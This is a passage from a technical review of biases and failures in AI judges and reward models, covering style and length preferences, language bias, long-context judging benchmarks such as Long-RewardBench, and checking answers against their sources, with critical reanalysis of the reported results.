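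The scalar models had higher rates on the identity tests, averaging 26% for gender and 32% for race, against 18% and 24% for the generative judges. These rates are harder to interpret, because a judge might mark down an answer about decimals that opens with a statement of the writer's race, whatever the race, for being irrelevant. Zhou, Huang and colleagues compared the prefixed answer with the same answer without a prefix, but a neutral prefix such as "I am left-handed" would have been a better control.

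### When the wrong answer is more elaborate

All these judges date from 2025 or earlier. Subramanian tested newer ones on RM-Bench, a test set that has a correct and an incorrect answer to each request, each written at several levels of elaboration. The same two answers can therefore be compared when the correct one is more elaborate than the incorrect one, equally elaborate, or less elaborate.

On RM-Bench, the judges' accuracy was 11 to 33 points lower on pairs where the wrong answer was more elaborate than on pairs where the correct answer was more elaborate. The gap was 11.3 points for GPT-5.6 without reasoning (8.7 in a separate breakdown), 19.2 for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 33.1 for Clef-flash, a small decision model. When Subramanian ran four of the decision models on all 11,943 pairs instead of a sample of 1,350, their gaps shrank from between 13 and 23 points to between 9 and 17. Subramanian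 didn't run the reasoning judges on RM-Bench, so it isn't known whether they have the same weakness.

When a judge favours more elaborate answers, its accuracy depends on how often the better answer in the test set is the more elaborate one. The decision model pplx-decider was right on 92.0% of pairs when the correct answer was more elaborate, 84.9% when the styles matched and 68.7% when the wrong answer was more elaborate. On pairs whose styles differ, this judge will score about 87% if the better answer is the more elaborate one in 80% of them, and about 73% if that share is 20%.

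Giving the judge a reference answer removed the gap. Jev, another decision model, scored between 89.6% and 90.1% at all three levels when it only had to check whether an answer's conclusion matched the reference. This method works only for questions with one checkable answer. Scoring each answer separately against a checklist works for more kinds of questions, and it cut pplx-decider's gap from 23.3 to 9.6 points.

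Extra length alone misleads these judges less often. On pairs from CALM, an older collection of bias tests, making the rejected answer longer left 94% to 99% of pairwise verdicts unchanged. The effect of length probably depends a good deal on how difficult the pair is, as position bias does. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* tested seven judges on 2,092 pairs, each with a correct answer and one containing a planted error. On the full set, most judges scored above 90% on most measures, including those for style and length.

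The results were much worse on the 245 pairs that at least one of the seven judges got wrong. A judge passed the length test on a pair only if it chose correctly both before and after the flawed answer doubled in length. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed on 84.7% of these pairs, Llama 3.3 on 32.2% and GPT-4o on 20.4%. Llama's pass rate was 73.9% when the rewriting polished the style instead of adding length. Choosing pairs that judges had already failed lowers all of these scores, but it doesn't explain why Llama did so much worse with added length than with polished style.

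### When length and detail are quality

These preferences are not necessarily biases. Longer answers, for example, are often better because they cover more cases or show their working, so a judge that favours them may be responding to their content. Ordinary pairs of answers don't show whether the judge is responding to content or to length. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* adds that if two answers come from different models, their styles may already have influenced the human label, so rewriting them afterwards can make the label wrong.

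Padding a wrong answer avoids this problem. Repetition can't make 0.11 larger than 0.9 and adds no information, so a judge that switches to the padded answer has made a mistake, even if longer answers are usually better. Shortening the better answer or making its tone unpleasant is a weaker test, because either change can make the answer worse. JudgeBiasBench changes both answers at once, so it depends heavily on Gemini's second check. Many of its requests also have no single correct answer. For example, people may well prefer the losing draft of a cover letter once it gains some specific details.

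Subramanian gave judges CALM pairs with the better answer rewritten in an angry tone. Claude Opus 5.5 with reasoning kept its original verdict on only 9% of pairs, and GPT-5.6 with reasoning kept its verdict on 14%. Two models had checked that most of the rewrites preserved the content. But many people would also rather not have an angry answer, so it is hard to say that the judges were wrong or that this is a bias. Adding a made-up book reference to the worse answer changed about 30% of verdicts, even for the reasoning judges, which is much harder to defend.

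### Changing the form of the answers

A judge should also keep its preference when the answers change in form but not in meaning. Zang and colleagues tested this on 26 reward models, most of them scalar and three generative. They used chat requests from RM-Bench and looked for drops in each model's confidence in the better answer.

Making the answers longer lowered confidence by a statistically significant amount in only 4 of the 26 models, and rewriting them in Markdown did so in 9. Replacing words with synonyms lowered confidence in 20 models, and translating the answers lowered it in 22, including all three generative ones. Some of this may come from the rewriting itself, since a near-synonym can make a precise statement less accurate. Even so, many of these models seem to rely heavily on particular wording.

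Zang and colleagues also tested whether the weakness carries over into training. They picked five reward models with small drops in confidence and five with large ones, and used each to train two copies of the same chatbot, one on ordinary material and one on material with altered prompts and styles. The larger the reward model's drops, the more often the second copy lost to the first, with a rank correlation of −0.88. GPT-5 judged the comparisons under instructions to ignore style, so the result depends on its ability to do so, which many other judges lack.

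### English answers and familiar text

In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave seven judges, including GPT-5.1 and Llama 3.3, a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question, one in English and the other in one of 14 other languages. They took the questions from a professionally translated knowledge test and instructed the judges to disregard the language of the answers.

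Bias here is the judge's accuracy when the correct answer is in English minus its accuracy when the correct answer is in the other language. A judge that scores 85% in the first case and 75% in the second leans towards English by 10 points. When the question was in English, most of the judges leaned towards English answers. When the question was in the other language, Aya-Expanse still leaned towards English almost every time, while M-Prometheus, a judge trained on several languages, usually leaned towards the language of the question.

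When both answers were in the same language, accuracy was highest for European languages and lowest for Swahili and Yoruba. The differences were larger in subjects such as psychology and business than in mathematics. This variation looks more like error than bias, because a judge that reads Yoruba poorly will miss mistakes in it.

The lean towards English may come from a preference for familiar text. Researchers measure familiarity by perplexity, which is low when a model gives a high probability to each token of a text. Perplexity is e to the power of the average negative log probability per token. If a model gives the two tokens of a short answer probabilities of 0.5 and 0.125, the perplexity is 4, the same as if four tokens had been equally likely at each step.

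Familiarity might also explain self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own answers over equally good ones from other models. Zhou, Luo and colleagues cite two studies on this. Panickssery and colleagues documented the tendency in 2024, and Wataoka and colleagues suggested in 2025 that judges may favour any low-perplexity text (text that is predictable to the judge), whoever wrote it.

Perplexity does not fully explain the language bias. M-Prometheus was more likely to choose an English answer over a Chinese answer with the same perplexity than over another English answer with the same perplexity. The correlation between its preference and the difference in log perplexity was about −0.3 to −0.4, so perplexity accounts for roughly 9% to 16% of the variation.

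Zhou, Luo and colleagues then fitted two regressions, one that predicted the preference from perplexity alone and one that also included the language:

preference = β₀ + β₁ × (difference in log perplexity) + γ(language).

Adding the language term improved the fit most for languages with little training data, such as Yoruba, and much less for Chinese. Familiarity therefore seems to be part of the explanation, though how much is hard to measure. To measure perplexity, the team had GPT-4.1 rephrase each answer in the judge's own style. This adds noise, which the team acknowledges could make perplexity look less important than it is. Languages also differ in how a model splits them into tokens, so equal perplexity may not mean equal familiarity.

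*Conditional Accuracy Profiles* offers a partial check on self-preference. GPT-4o wrote all the flawed answers in its main test set but ranked sixth of seven as a judge, so writing them gave it no obvious advantage. Self-preference could still explain the low rank, because a judge that favours its own text would choose the flawed answers. But when Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the flawed answers instead, the judges ranked in much the same order on most measures, which suggests that self-preference wasn't the main reason for GPT-4o's low rank.

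The same work used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to check the judges' written explanations. In a sample of 26 explanations by other Claude models, Sonnet 4.6 approved 50%, while GPT-4o approved 69% and a human annotator 73%. In this small sample, Sonnet 4.6 was harsher on its own model family than GPT-4o or the human annotator was.

### Training a judge to resist

Zhou, Huang and colleagues also tried to train the biases out. For each ordinary training pair, GPT-4o wrote additional wrong answers that contained subtle errors and prominently displayed one of the misleading features. They trained a generative judge by reinforcement learning. For scalar models, they used a loss that compares the chosen answer with all the wrong ones at once:

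loss = −log [ e^(s(chosen)/τ) / ( e^(s(chosen)/τ) + e^(s(rejected)/τ) + Σ e^(s(biased)/τ) ) ].

Here s is the score, the sum runs over the additional wrong answers, and τ sets how strongly score differences count. With τ = 1 and no additional answers, this is the Bradley-Terry loss.

The table compares this bias-aware training with training on ordinary pairs. The bias rate is the share of correct verdicts that became wrong on JudgeBiasBench, so lower is better. The other columns give accuracy on general test sets, where the generative judge had to be right in both answer orders. Its accuracy therefore isn't comparable with that of the scalar models.

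| Judge | Training | Bias rate | RewardBench | JudgeBench | RMB | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generative, Qwen2.5-7B | Ordinary | 20.7% | 80.4% | 53.4% | 61.6% | 61.8% |
| Generative, Qwen2.5-7B | Bias-aware | 10.8% | 79.7% | 49.7% | 60.7% | 59.3% |
| Scalar, Qwen2.5-7B | Ordinary | 33.3% | 89.9% | 60.9% | 71.0% | 69.8% |
| Scalar, Qwen2.5-7B | Bias-aware | 12.2% | 90.6% | 58.3% | 71.6% | 71.3% |
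| Scalar, Llama-3.1-8B | Ordinary | 31.2% | 89.4% | 60.6% | 72.1% | 67.3% |
| Scalar, Llama-3.1-8B | Bias-aware | 9.3% | 89.9% | 56.6% | 73.0% | 70.1% |

Bias-aware training cut the bias rate by about half for the generative judge and by around two thirds for the two scalar models. The generative judge lost some accuracy on every general test set. The scalar models improved slightly on three of those sets, but all three judges lost 2.6 to 4.0 points on JudgeBench's difficult pairs. Adding more bias-aware pairs didn't lower the generative judge's bias rate further. The rate was 10.8% with one bias-aware pair per four ordinary pairs, and 15.1%, 11.1% and 11.9% with two, three and four, while accuracy on RMB fell steadily from 60.7% to 53.2%.

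The trained judges may also have overcorrected. All three became 5 to 6.5 points more accurate on the altered pairs than on the originals, although a misleading feature should make a pair harder to judge. In the tests of writing style, the longer or more polished answer is always the worse one, so a judge can do well by learning to penalize length and polish. RM-Bench also includes pairs in which the more elaborate answer is better. The scalar models gained accuracy on those pairs, so they can't simply have reversed their preference. The generative judge lost 2.5 points on RM-Bench and may still have overcorrected.

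## Judging when the context grows to 128,000 tokens

Most tests of position and style bias use short prompts. But a judge may have to read a contract, a code base or the full record of an AI agent's research to tell which of two answers fits the material better. A model's context window is the most text it can read at once. Many models now have windows of at least 128,000 tokens (128K), about the length of a novel.

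In October 2025, Tang and colleagues reported that judges' accuracy drops below 50% once the context passes 4K tokens, far short of 128K. Their fuller results only partly support this. Many of the failures were probably replies without a readable verdict rather than bad judgements. In a November 2026 retest, GPT-5.6 was about as accurate at 32K as at 4K.

### How Long-RewardBench makes its pairs

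Tang and colleagues built the Long-RewardBench test set, with 1,000 pairs of answers and 900 sets of two to four answers to rank. They took questions, documents and reference answers from existing long-context tests and had several language models answer the questions. They then scored each answer against the reference with an automatic metric and treated the higher-scoring answer as the correct choice. The tasks include answering questions about a document, summarising it, citing it and working with code.

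Half of the pairs compare answers from different models. In the other half, one model wrote both answers, one of them from a damaged prompt. For example, the team removed the document that held the key fact, cut thousands of tokens from the context or added thousands of tokens of distracting text. The preferred answer usually scored 40% to 80% higher than the other.

This procedure produces labels even when the context is so long that a human rater might need hours for a single pair, but the labels' accuracy depends on the metric. For summaries, the metric is ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, allowing gaps. If the reference summary is "The council rejected the plan," the false summary "The council approved the plan" shares four of its five words, while the true summary "Councillors voted it down" shares none. Requiring a large gap in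 scores doesn't prevent this kind of error.

A judge may also pick the better answer without reading the document, because an answer written from a damaged prompt can be obviously vague or incomplete. Running the judges with the document removed would show how often this happens.

### Accuracy at each length

The claim about 4K tokens comes from a pilot with four generative judges. They judged pairs of answers to questions about a single document and to synthetic reasoning problems, with 150 pairs for each of seven length intervals. Below 1K tokens most of the judges did well, and Skywork-Critic-70B, a judge trained from Llama 3.1, was right on nearly 100% of the document questions. At 4K all four were below 50% accuracy, and they stayed below it at longer lengths. At 128K Llama-3.3-70B scored 0% on the synthetic problems.

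The full results, which cover all seven kinds of task, are quite different from the pilot's at 4K. Nine of the twelve judges scored above 50% before any extra training, including all three that were also in the pilot. Llama-3.3-70B scored 74.9%. The pilot's synthetic problems may partly explain the difference, because they scatter a few relevant facts through unrelated text. In *100-LongBench*, Yang, Jin and colleagues criticise some tests of this kind as too artificial to represent real use.

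The table gives the full results for seven of these judges. Con-J-7B is the generative judge that Ye and colleagues trained on its own correct and incorrect verdicts, and "Gemini" refers to Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's proprietary model.

| Judge | 4K | 8K | 16K | 32K | 64K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 61.4% | 57.1% | 59.6% | 64.2% | 69.8% | 80.8% |
| Gemini | 57.9% | 49.0% | 57.5% | 56.5% | 64.7% | 80.9% |
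| Skywork-Critic-8B | 59.5% | 58.1% | 60.5% | 52.0% | 59.0% | 42.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 74.9% | 59.7% | 44.5% | 32.8% | 45.7% | 36.5% |
| Hermes-3-70B | 61.4% | 42.4% | 30.1% | 20.4% | 15.5% | 9.6% |
| Con-J-7B | 65.4% | 55.0% | 27.4% | 16.8% | 19.0% | 0.8% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 44.0% | 13.6% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Most of these percentages fit groups of 295, 191, 146, 137, 116 and 115 pairs, which add up to 1,000. With 115 pairs, a score near 50% has a sampling error of about 9 points either way, so Skywork-Critic-8B's 42.6% at 128K is compatible with guessing. Hermes and Con-J score far too low for guessing to explain their results.

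### Wrong verdicts and missing verdicts

Since guessing would give about 50%, a score far below that needs another explanation, and the likeliest one is that the judge often gave no usable verdict. Its measured accuracy is then

accuracy = share of valid replies × accuracy on the valid replies.

Con-J scored 0.8% at 128K tokens, which is a single correct verdict on 115 pairs. If its valid verdicts were right half the time, only 1.6% of its replies were valid, and even fewer were valid if those verdicts were right more often.

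The same arithmetic leaves open whether Llama-3.3-70B's judgement got worse. Its score of 36.5% at 128K could mean that 73% of its replies were valid and no better than chance. It could also mean that 49% were valid and as accurate as its verdicts at 4K. In the second case, the long context would have made the model much less able to finish the task without affecting its judgement. Tang and colleagues attribute the scores below chance to replies in the wrong format, although they also describe the results as a collapse in judgement.

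A judge could also score below 50% by being systematically wrong. For example, a judge that always picked the first answer would score below 50% if the better answer usually came second. But its score would be near zero only if the better answer almost always came second.

Some of the zeros occur because the prompts are too long for the judge's context window. Gemma-2-27B has a window of 8K tokens, so it can't read the longer prompts. Con-J has a window of 32K, so it can't read those in the last two columns. But that doesn't explain its 27.4% at 16K, where the whole prompt should fit. In *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026), judges did worse on prompts that had to be cut to fit their windows. Most of them also did worse than the best judge on prompts that fitted, so a small window was only part of their problem.

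### Different tasks at different lengths

Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen2.5-72B were most accurate at 128K, where they scored about 20 points higher than at 4K. The 128K pairs are probably easier for a judge that can handle their length, since a model is unlikely to judge better because it has thirty times as much to read.

The mix of tasks changes greatly with length. Across the whole benchmark, including the ranking sets, summaries make up 36% of the items at 4K and safety questions 24%. At 128K there are no safety questions, 45% of the items are questions about a single document, and 21% are about the result of running code. Citation tasks make up 44% of the items at 16K and are absent at 128K. Differences in results between lengths therefore reflect the change in tasks as well as the change in length.

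Comparing judges within a column avoids this problem, because they all judge the same pairs. Llama-3.3-70B was 13.5 points ahead of Qwen2.5-72B at 4K and 44.3 points behind at 128K, so it got much worse relative to Qwen as the context grew. The changing mix may even hide some of the decline, because a judge whose score stays flat is not benefiting from the easier pairs at the longest lengths.

A cleaner experiment would keep the question and the two answers fixed and vary only the amount of irrelevant text around the key passages. Any drop in accuracy would then come from the added text.

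### The ranking scores

Besides the pairs, the judges ranked 300 sets each of two, three and four answers. The results look very poor, but they depend on a scoring rule that Tang and colleagues describe in two incompatible ways.

Their formula scores a ranking by the share of answers in the correct position. If the right order is A, B, C, D and a judge ranks them A, C, B, D, two of the four are correct and the score is 50%. A random ranking puts one answer in the correct position on average, however many answers there are, so guessing should score 50% with two answers, 33.3% with three and 25% with four. But their table lists chance levels of 50%, 16.7% and 4.2%, which are the chances of getting the entire order right.

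Skywork-Critic-8B scored 0.1% on the sets of three. One correct position out of 900 is 0.11%, while one perfect ranking out of 300 would be 0.33%. The scores therefore count correct positions, not perfect rankings, so the higher chance levels are the right ones.

After long-context training, Con-J scored 18.3% on sets of four, which is more than four times the chance level in the table but well below the true chance level of 25%. Every generative judge, trained or untrained, scored below true chance on all three set sizes.

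Invalid replies could explain below-chance scores in generative judges, but not in Skywork-Reward-V2, a scalar model that scored 41.0%, 20.3% and 16.2%, all below chance. GRM-Llama3-8B, the other scalar model tested, scored 55.7%, 33.6% and 24.7%, which is somewhat above chance on sets of two and close to it on the larger sets. On the pairs, Skywork-Reward-V2 picked the better answer 59% to 83% of the time, depending on the task. A model that does well on pairs shouldn't rank worse than chance, so the ranking labels or the scoring program probably contain an error. The pairs are much better evidence of how well these models judge.

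### What the judges do with a long document

Tang and colleagues read the failed replies and describe two common patterns. In one, the judge doesn't follow the required format or writes a judgement that doesn't use the document. In the other, the rationale contradicts the verdict, as when a judge explains that the document supports answer A and then chooses B. Tang and colleagues give examples of both patterns but don't count them.

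Contradictory replies do more harm in training than malformed ones. A program can detect a missing verdict and discard the reply, but it will accept the wrong letter as a normal verdict and reward the wrong answer. The team concludes from the contradictions that the judges can still evaluate long material to some extent but lose track of their instructions. That is plausible for replies with a correct rationale, but not for those that ignore the document.

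The team also looked at attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier tokens when producing the next one. They compared two measures on a synthetic task in which they knew where the relevant and distracting facts were.

The first is the share of a fact's tokens that receive a high attention weight. If a fact has 20 tokens and 5 of them are among the most heavily weighted in the whole input, the share is 25%. The second measure estimates how much each token influences the prediction. For each layer of the network, it is

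influence = Σ |A × ∂L/∂A|,

where A is the attention weight, L is the loss on the correct answer, and the sum runs over the attention heads. It is large when the model gives a token some weight and a small change in that weight would change the loss considerably.

By the first measure, the relevant facts received too little attention and unrelated text received a lot, although the facts had a large influence by the second measure. This fits the idea that judges fail because they don't find the right passage, but doesn't establish it, because the team observed the attention and the errors together without changing either. Attention weights are also an imperfect record of what a model uses. An early layer can copy information from a fact into a later token, and the following layers can then read it there without attending to the fact itself. An experimenter could test the explanation by increasing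 the attention to the relevant passage, or deleting the distracting text, and seeing whether the verdict improves.

Other tests show that models have trouble reading long inputs even when they aren't judging anything. In *General Decision Models* (2026), the decision model Jev answered 93.5% of questions correctly with 4K to 8K tokens of material and 74.5% with around 20K. Jev, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3 were all least accurate when the relevant sentence was near the middle of the text. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compared 26 models at 32K and 128K tokens and found that accuracy was lower at 128K for all but one, which was very poor at both lengths. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy fell by 28.3 points.

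A judge built on such a model will have the same weakness. But this can't fully explain Llama-3.3-70B's results, because its accuracy as a judge had already fallen to 32.8% at 32K and didn't fall further at 128K.

### Extending the window

To let a judge handle longer inputs, Tang and colleagues extended Con-J's context window from 32K to 128K tokens in two ways. The first, YaRN, needs no training. A model represents each token's position numerically and has learned to handle only a certain range of positions, so YaRN rescales the positions in a longer text to fit that range. The second was to fine-tune the judge on longer examples.

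Both methods improved accuracy on long contexts somewhat, but they made Con-J considerably worse on RewardBench, which has short prompts. A judge that can accept 128K tokens still has to find the relevant passage, and neither method specifically teaches it to do that.

The fine-tuning was fairly weak because the team padded short training examples with zeros or cut long ones to reach the target length. Padding contains no text, so training on it can't teach the model to pick out a relevant passage from real text. Fine-tuning on realistic long documents might have worked better.

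### Training on short passages in long documents

The team's main proposal is a training method they call LongRM. The difficulty is that a judge needs correct examples to learn from, and strong models are themselves unreliable on very long documents. The team gets around this by having the strong model judge a short version:

1. Weaker models answer questions about a long document, which produces answers of varying quality.
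2. The team identifies the passages that matter for the question and removes the rest.
3. A strong model sees only those passages, the question and the reference answer, and writes a judgement with a score.
4. The team puts the removed text back around the passages, up to the target length, and trains the judge to write the same judgement from the full document.

The judge therefore learns to reach the same conclusion from 128K tokens that a stronger model reached from a short extract. The team also trains it on ordinary short examples so that it doesn't forget how to handle them.

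A judgement based on a shortened context can be false for the full document. In one example from the paper, a model answers a question about earthquakes by discussing a kidney disease, which it attributes to "Passage 21". The strong model criticises the answer for citing a passage that isn't in the context, but it was given only the extract, and the full document may contain Passage 21. The low score is still right, because kidney disease has nothing to do with the question. But the trained judge may learn to write that a passage is missing when it is there.

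The second stage trains the judge to prefer some judgements over others. Several strong models score each answer separately and explain their scores. The team keeps an explanation whose score agrees with the majority as the good example and uses those with outlying scores as bad ones. The loss for one good judgement and two bad ones is

loss = −log sigmoid(β × ℓ(good) − β × average ℓ(bad) − γ),

where ℓ is the average log probability per token that the judge gives to a judgement. The setting β controls how strongly differences count, and γ is the margin by which the good judgement should win. With β = 2.5 and γ = 0.5, two equally probable judgements give a loss of 0.97. If the good one averages −0.6 per token and the bad ones −1.0, the loss falls to 0.47. Averaging per token keeps the judge from favouring short judgements merely because they contain fewer tokens.

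The procedure at this stage checks whether a score agrees with the scores of other models, although the team describes its aim as consistency between rationale and verdict. A rationale that several strong models share will count as good even if it misreads the document.

### What the training improved

The table shows the results before and after both stages. Each of the first three result columns covers pairs at a single length, and the fourth gives the average over all six lengths.

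| Judge | 4K | 8K | 128K | Average, 4K to 128K | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Con-J-7B | 65.4% → 65.4% | 55.0% → 55.4% | 0.8% → 73.9% | 30.7% → 58.4% | 84.4% → 84.3% |
| Selene-Mini-8B | 58.0% → 64.1% | 58.0% → 53.4% | 57.0% → 81.7% | 56.5% → 63.9% | 82.1% → 82.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.5% → 62.7% | 50.3% → 52.4% | 49.6% → 80.9% | 45.5% → 61.0% | 70.6% → 73.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 53.9% → 60.3% | 48.2% → 51.8% | 25.2% → 87.0% | 38.4% → 62.1% | 81.5% → 78.1% |

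The gains from training are very large at 128K, where Con-J went from one correct verdict out of 115 to about 85, far better than guessing. But Con-J didn't improve at 4K or 8K, where it could already give verdicts. At 8K all four trained judges scored between 51.8% and 55.4%, which is within sampling error of a coin flip. So training probably helps in large part by enabling judges to return a verdict from a long prompt, and its effect on the quality of their judgement is less clear.

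The results by stage suggest the same conclusion. The first stage, which teaches the output format among other things, raised Con-J's average from 30.7% to 53.1%, and the second added 5.3 points. For Selene and Llama-3.1-8B, the second stage added less than one point.

The models mostly kept their short-context ability, except Qwen3-8B. Its RewardBench score fell by 3.4 points overall, with drops of 5.9 on difficult chat requests and 5.2 on reasoning. Tang and colleagues suggest that the new data disrupted a model that already did well on the benchmark, but they don't settle the question.

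They also report that their small judges match Gemini 2.5 Pro and beat models with around 70 billion parameters. On the pairs, the trained judges averaged 58.4% to 63.9%, against 61.1% for Gemini, so they do match it. They also beat Llama-3.3-70B and two other models of about that size, but not Qwen2.5-72B, which reached 65.5% without any of this training.

A more practical test is whether such a judge helps to train another model. The team had a model write two answers to each of 4,000 long prompts, kept the one the judge preferred and trained the model on it. On LongBench, a set of long-document tasks, Llama-3.1-8B improved from 34.97 to 35.90 with the trained Con-J as judge and fell to 34.56 with the original one. Qwen3-8B improved from 37.81 to 38.01 with its own trained version as judge and fell to 37.54 with its original version. The trained judges gave better results both times, but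 the differences are so small that they could easily come from chance variation between training runs.

### Scalar models on long contexts

Scalar reward models are a useful comparison because they can't return an invalid verdict. Tang and colleagues tested two. The better one, Skywork-Reward-V2 with 8 billion parameters, averaged 72.8% on the pairs across the seven tasks before any long-context training. Qwen2.5-72B averaged 64.5%, the trained Qwen3-8B 61.3% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 58.8%.

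The long-context training raised the overall scores of the two scalar models by only 2 to 3 points, from 47.6% to 50.5% for GRM-Llama3-8B and from 50.1% to 52.4% for Skywork. About half of the overall score comes from the doubtful ranking tasks, and these account for all of Skywork's gain. Its average on the pairs fell slightly, from 72.8% to 72.4%. It improved a lot on document questions but got worse on summaries and safety.

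These results weaken the argument that reward models in general fail on long contexts, because a small scalar model chose well on material where generative judges of the same size performed at chance or below. Part of its advantage is that it always gives a judgement. It may also have recognised the better answer from its wording without using the document, in which case its 72.8% result is not evidence that it can check an answer against a long text.

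### Newer judges on the same pairs

The generative judges in these tests date from 2025 or earlier. In late 2026, Subramanian reran Long-RewardBench with newer models on 243 pairs ranging from 4K to 64K tokens. The generative judges wrote no rationales, so their verdicts could not contradict them. Across all the benchmarks in that work, fewer than 1% of these judges' replies were invalid, so nearly all of their errors should be wrong verdicts rather than missing ones.

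The results by length cover the 216 pairs that fit in the context window of Kev-4B, the small decision model that was very sensitive to answer order on JudgeBench. The number of pairs is in brackets. The last column covers all 243 pairs and counts unanswered ones as wrong.

| Judge | 4K (59) | 8K (59) | 16K (48) | 32K (41) | 64K (9) | All 243 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 with reasoning | 84.7% | 84.7% | 77.1% | 80.5% | 77.8% | 82.7% |
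| GPT-5.6 without reasoning | 83.1% | 84.7% | 72.9% | 80.5% | 88.9% | 81.3% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 72.9% | 76.3% | 75.0% | 58.5% | 55.6% | 73.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with reasoning | 79.7% | 71.2% | 64.6% | 73.2% | 66.7% | 71.8% |
| Jev | 78.0% | 66.1% | 66.7% | 61.0% | 77.8% | 70.8% |
| Kev-4B | 78.0% | 59.3% | 56.2% | 56.1% | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| d1-ultra | 76.3% | 66.1% | 39.6% | 19.5% | 0.0% | 45.9% |

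GPT-5.6's accuracy stays at around 81% with no steady decline as the context grows, so a long context doesn't have to ruin a judge. At 8K, it agreed with the labels on 50 of 59 pairs (84.7%), so most of the labels must be reasonable. The 2025 judges, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and the four LongRM judges, scored close to 50% at that length on the same benchmark, mainly because of their own errors rather than unreliable labels.

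At 4K, Kev-4B was as accurate as Jev and not far behind GPT-5.6, but its accuracy fell by almost 19 points at 8K. GPT-5.6 did slightly better at 8K than at 4K, so harder pairs probably don't explain Kev's drop. Kev's 44.4% at 64K is much weaker evidence because it comes from four correct verdicts out of nine, and its true accuracy there could be anywhere from about 14% to 79%. The full sample has only 17 pairs at 64K and none at 128K, so GPT-5.6 remains untested at the length of a novel.

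A strong judge on short prompts doesn't always lead on long ones. Opus 5.5 beat GPT-5.6 on JudgeBench but trailed it by about 11 points here. All of these scores come from a single order of the answers, so position bias may explain some of the differences.

The decision model d1-ultra also shows that a low score can be misleading. Its window is 32K tokens, and the service rejected 92 of the 243 prompts, most of them for being too long. These rejections make its accuracy appear to fall from 76.3% to zero, much like Con-J's, but it was right on 73.8% of the prompts it answered.

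For smaller judges, Subramanian suggests retrieving the relevant passages first and showing the judge only those. This applies the idea behind LongRM's training data at the time of judging. The judge no longer has to read 128K tokens, but its accuracy is limited by the quality of the search. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *LRBench and Judge-R1*, trained a judge to do the searching itself over several turns. On medical, legal and academic-review material, it was more accurate than judges that had to decide in a single turn. They also found that strong judges still struggle to spot subtle reasoning errors in long contexts, which is harder than choosing between two answers with a large gap in quality.

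## Checking an answer against its source

A judge can fail to check an answer against its source even when the source is short. The clearest evidence comes from ContextualJudgeBench, a Salesforce test set of 2,000 pairs of answers. Each pair comes with a source text, which averages about 1,000 tokens, or a page or two. Xu, Bansal and colleagues (2025) tested 20 generative judges on it in *Does Context Matter?*, showing each pair of answers in both orders. The best judge, OpenAI's reasoning model o1, picked the better answer both times on 55.3% of pairs, where random guessing would give 25%.

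### Which difference should decide

Two answers to the same question can differ in several ways at once. If one is more faithful to the source and the other covers more of it, a judge needs to know which quality matters more. Xu and colleagues put four criteria in order:

1. **Refusal.** If only one answer declines to answer, it wins if the context lacks the necessary information and loses otherwise.
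2. **Faithfulness.** If both answer the question, the one with better support in the context wins.
3. **Completeness.** If they are equally faithful, the one that covers more of the essential information wins.
4. **Conciseness.** If they are also equally complete, the one with less unnecessary material wins.

In one pair, the question is about the legal age to own a pistol in Michigan. According to the supplied text, an 18-year-old with a licence can buy one from a private seller, and a 21-year-old can buy one from a federally licensed dealer. One answer gives both ages, while the other gives only 18. Neither answer refuses, and the text supports both, so the fuller answer wins on completeness. Conciseness is not considered, even though the other answer is shorter. If the fuller answer had given 25 as the minimum age for buying from a dealer, it would have lost on faithfulness.

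To see whether people rank answers this way, Xu and colleagues looked at 411 pairs of summaries that annotators had scored both overall and on separate qualities. The overall winner was at least as factual as the loser in 94% of pairs, but that includes 301 pairs in which the two summaries were equally factual, which would have counted whichever one won. In the other 110, the more factual summary won about 77% of the time. People tend to follow this order, but not strictly, so a judge has to be told to use it, and every judge's prompt included it.

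Some of the benchmark's pairs come from existing human annotations. In others, a language model wrote one or both answers. For unfaithful answers, for example, the model had to write something that could be correct but that the context did not support. A judge that relies on its own knowledge may therefore prefer an unfaithful answer because it is true.

### Results by type of pair

The table gives consistent accuracy for four of the judges. SFRJudge-70B and Skywork-Critic-70B are Llama models with further training as judges.

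| Deciding criterion | o1 | SFRJudge-70B | GPT-4o | Skywork-Critic-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, answerable question | 96.0% | 87.6% | 64.0% | 82.4% |
| Refusal, unanswerable question | 48.4% | 32.4% | 52.0% | 11.2% |
| Faithfulness, questions | 84.4% | 60.8% | 68.0% | 48.0% |
| Faithfulness, summaries | 59.2% | 54.8% | 50.8% | 47.6% |
| Completeness, questions | 48.4% | 40.8% | 39.6% | 36.8% |
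| Completeness, summaries | 63.7% | 53.4% | 56.2% | 41.4% |
| Conciseness, questions | 15.3% | 44.7% | 12.9% | 21.6% |
| Conciseness, summaries | 27.0% | 36.1% | 22.5% | 27.9% |
| All pairs | 55.3% | 51.4% | 45.8% | 39.6% |

The overall averages make these judges look worse at checking facts than they are. Without the two conciseness rows, o1 averages 66.7%. It scores 15.3% on concise answers to questions, which is below chance, so it usually preferred the longer answer. Many of those longer answers contain extra quotations from the source. A judge could reasonably call them more complete, and completeness ranks above conciseness.

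Most of o1's errors did not depend on the order of the answers. It was right in both orders on 55.3% of pairs, right in only one on 13.0%, and wrong in both on 31.7%. Its average accuracy was about 62%.

OffsetBias, a small trained judge, was right in both orders on only 32.6% of pairs and in at least one order on 73.1%, so its average accuracy was about 53%. Xu and colleagues also point out that the 73.1% is higher than o1's figure, and suggest that training judges may raise the upper limit of what they can do. But tossing a coin for each order would be right at least once on 75% of pairs, so the 73.1% mostly reflects how often OffsetBias contradicts itself.

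### Preferring an invented answer to a refusal

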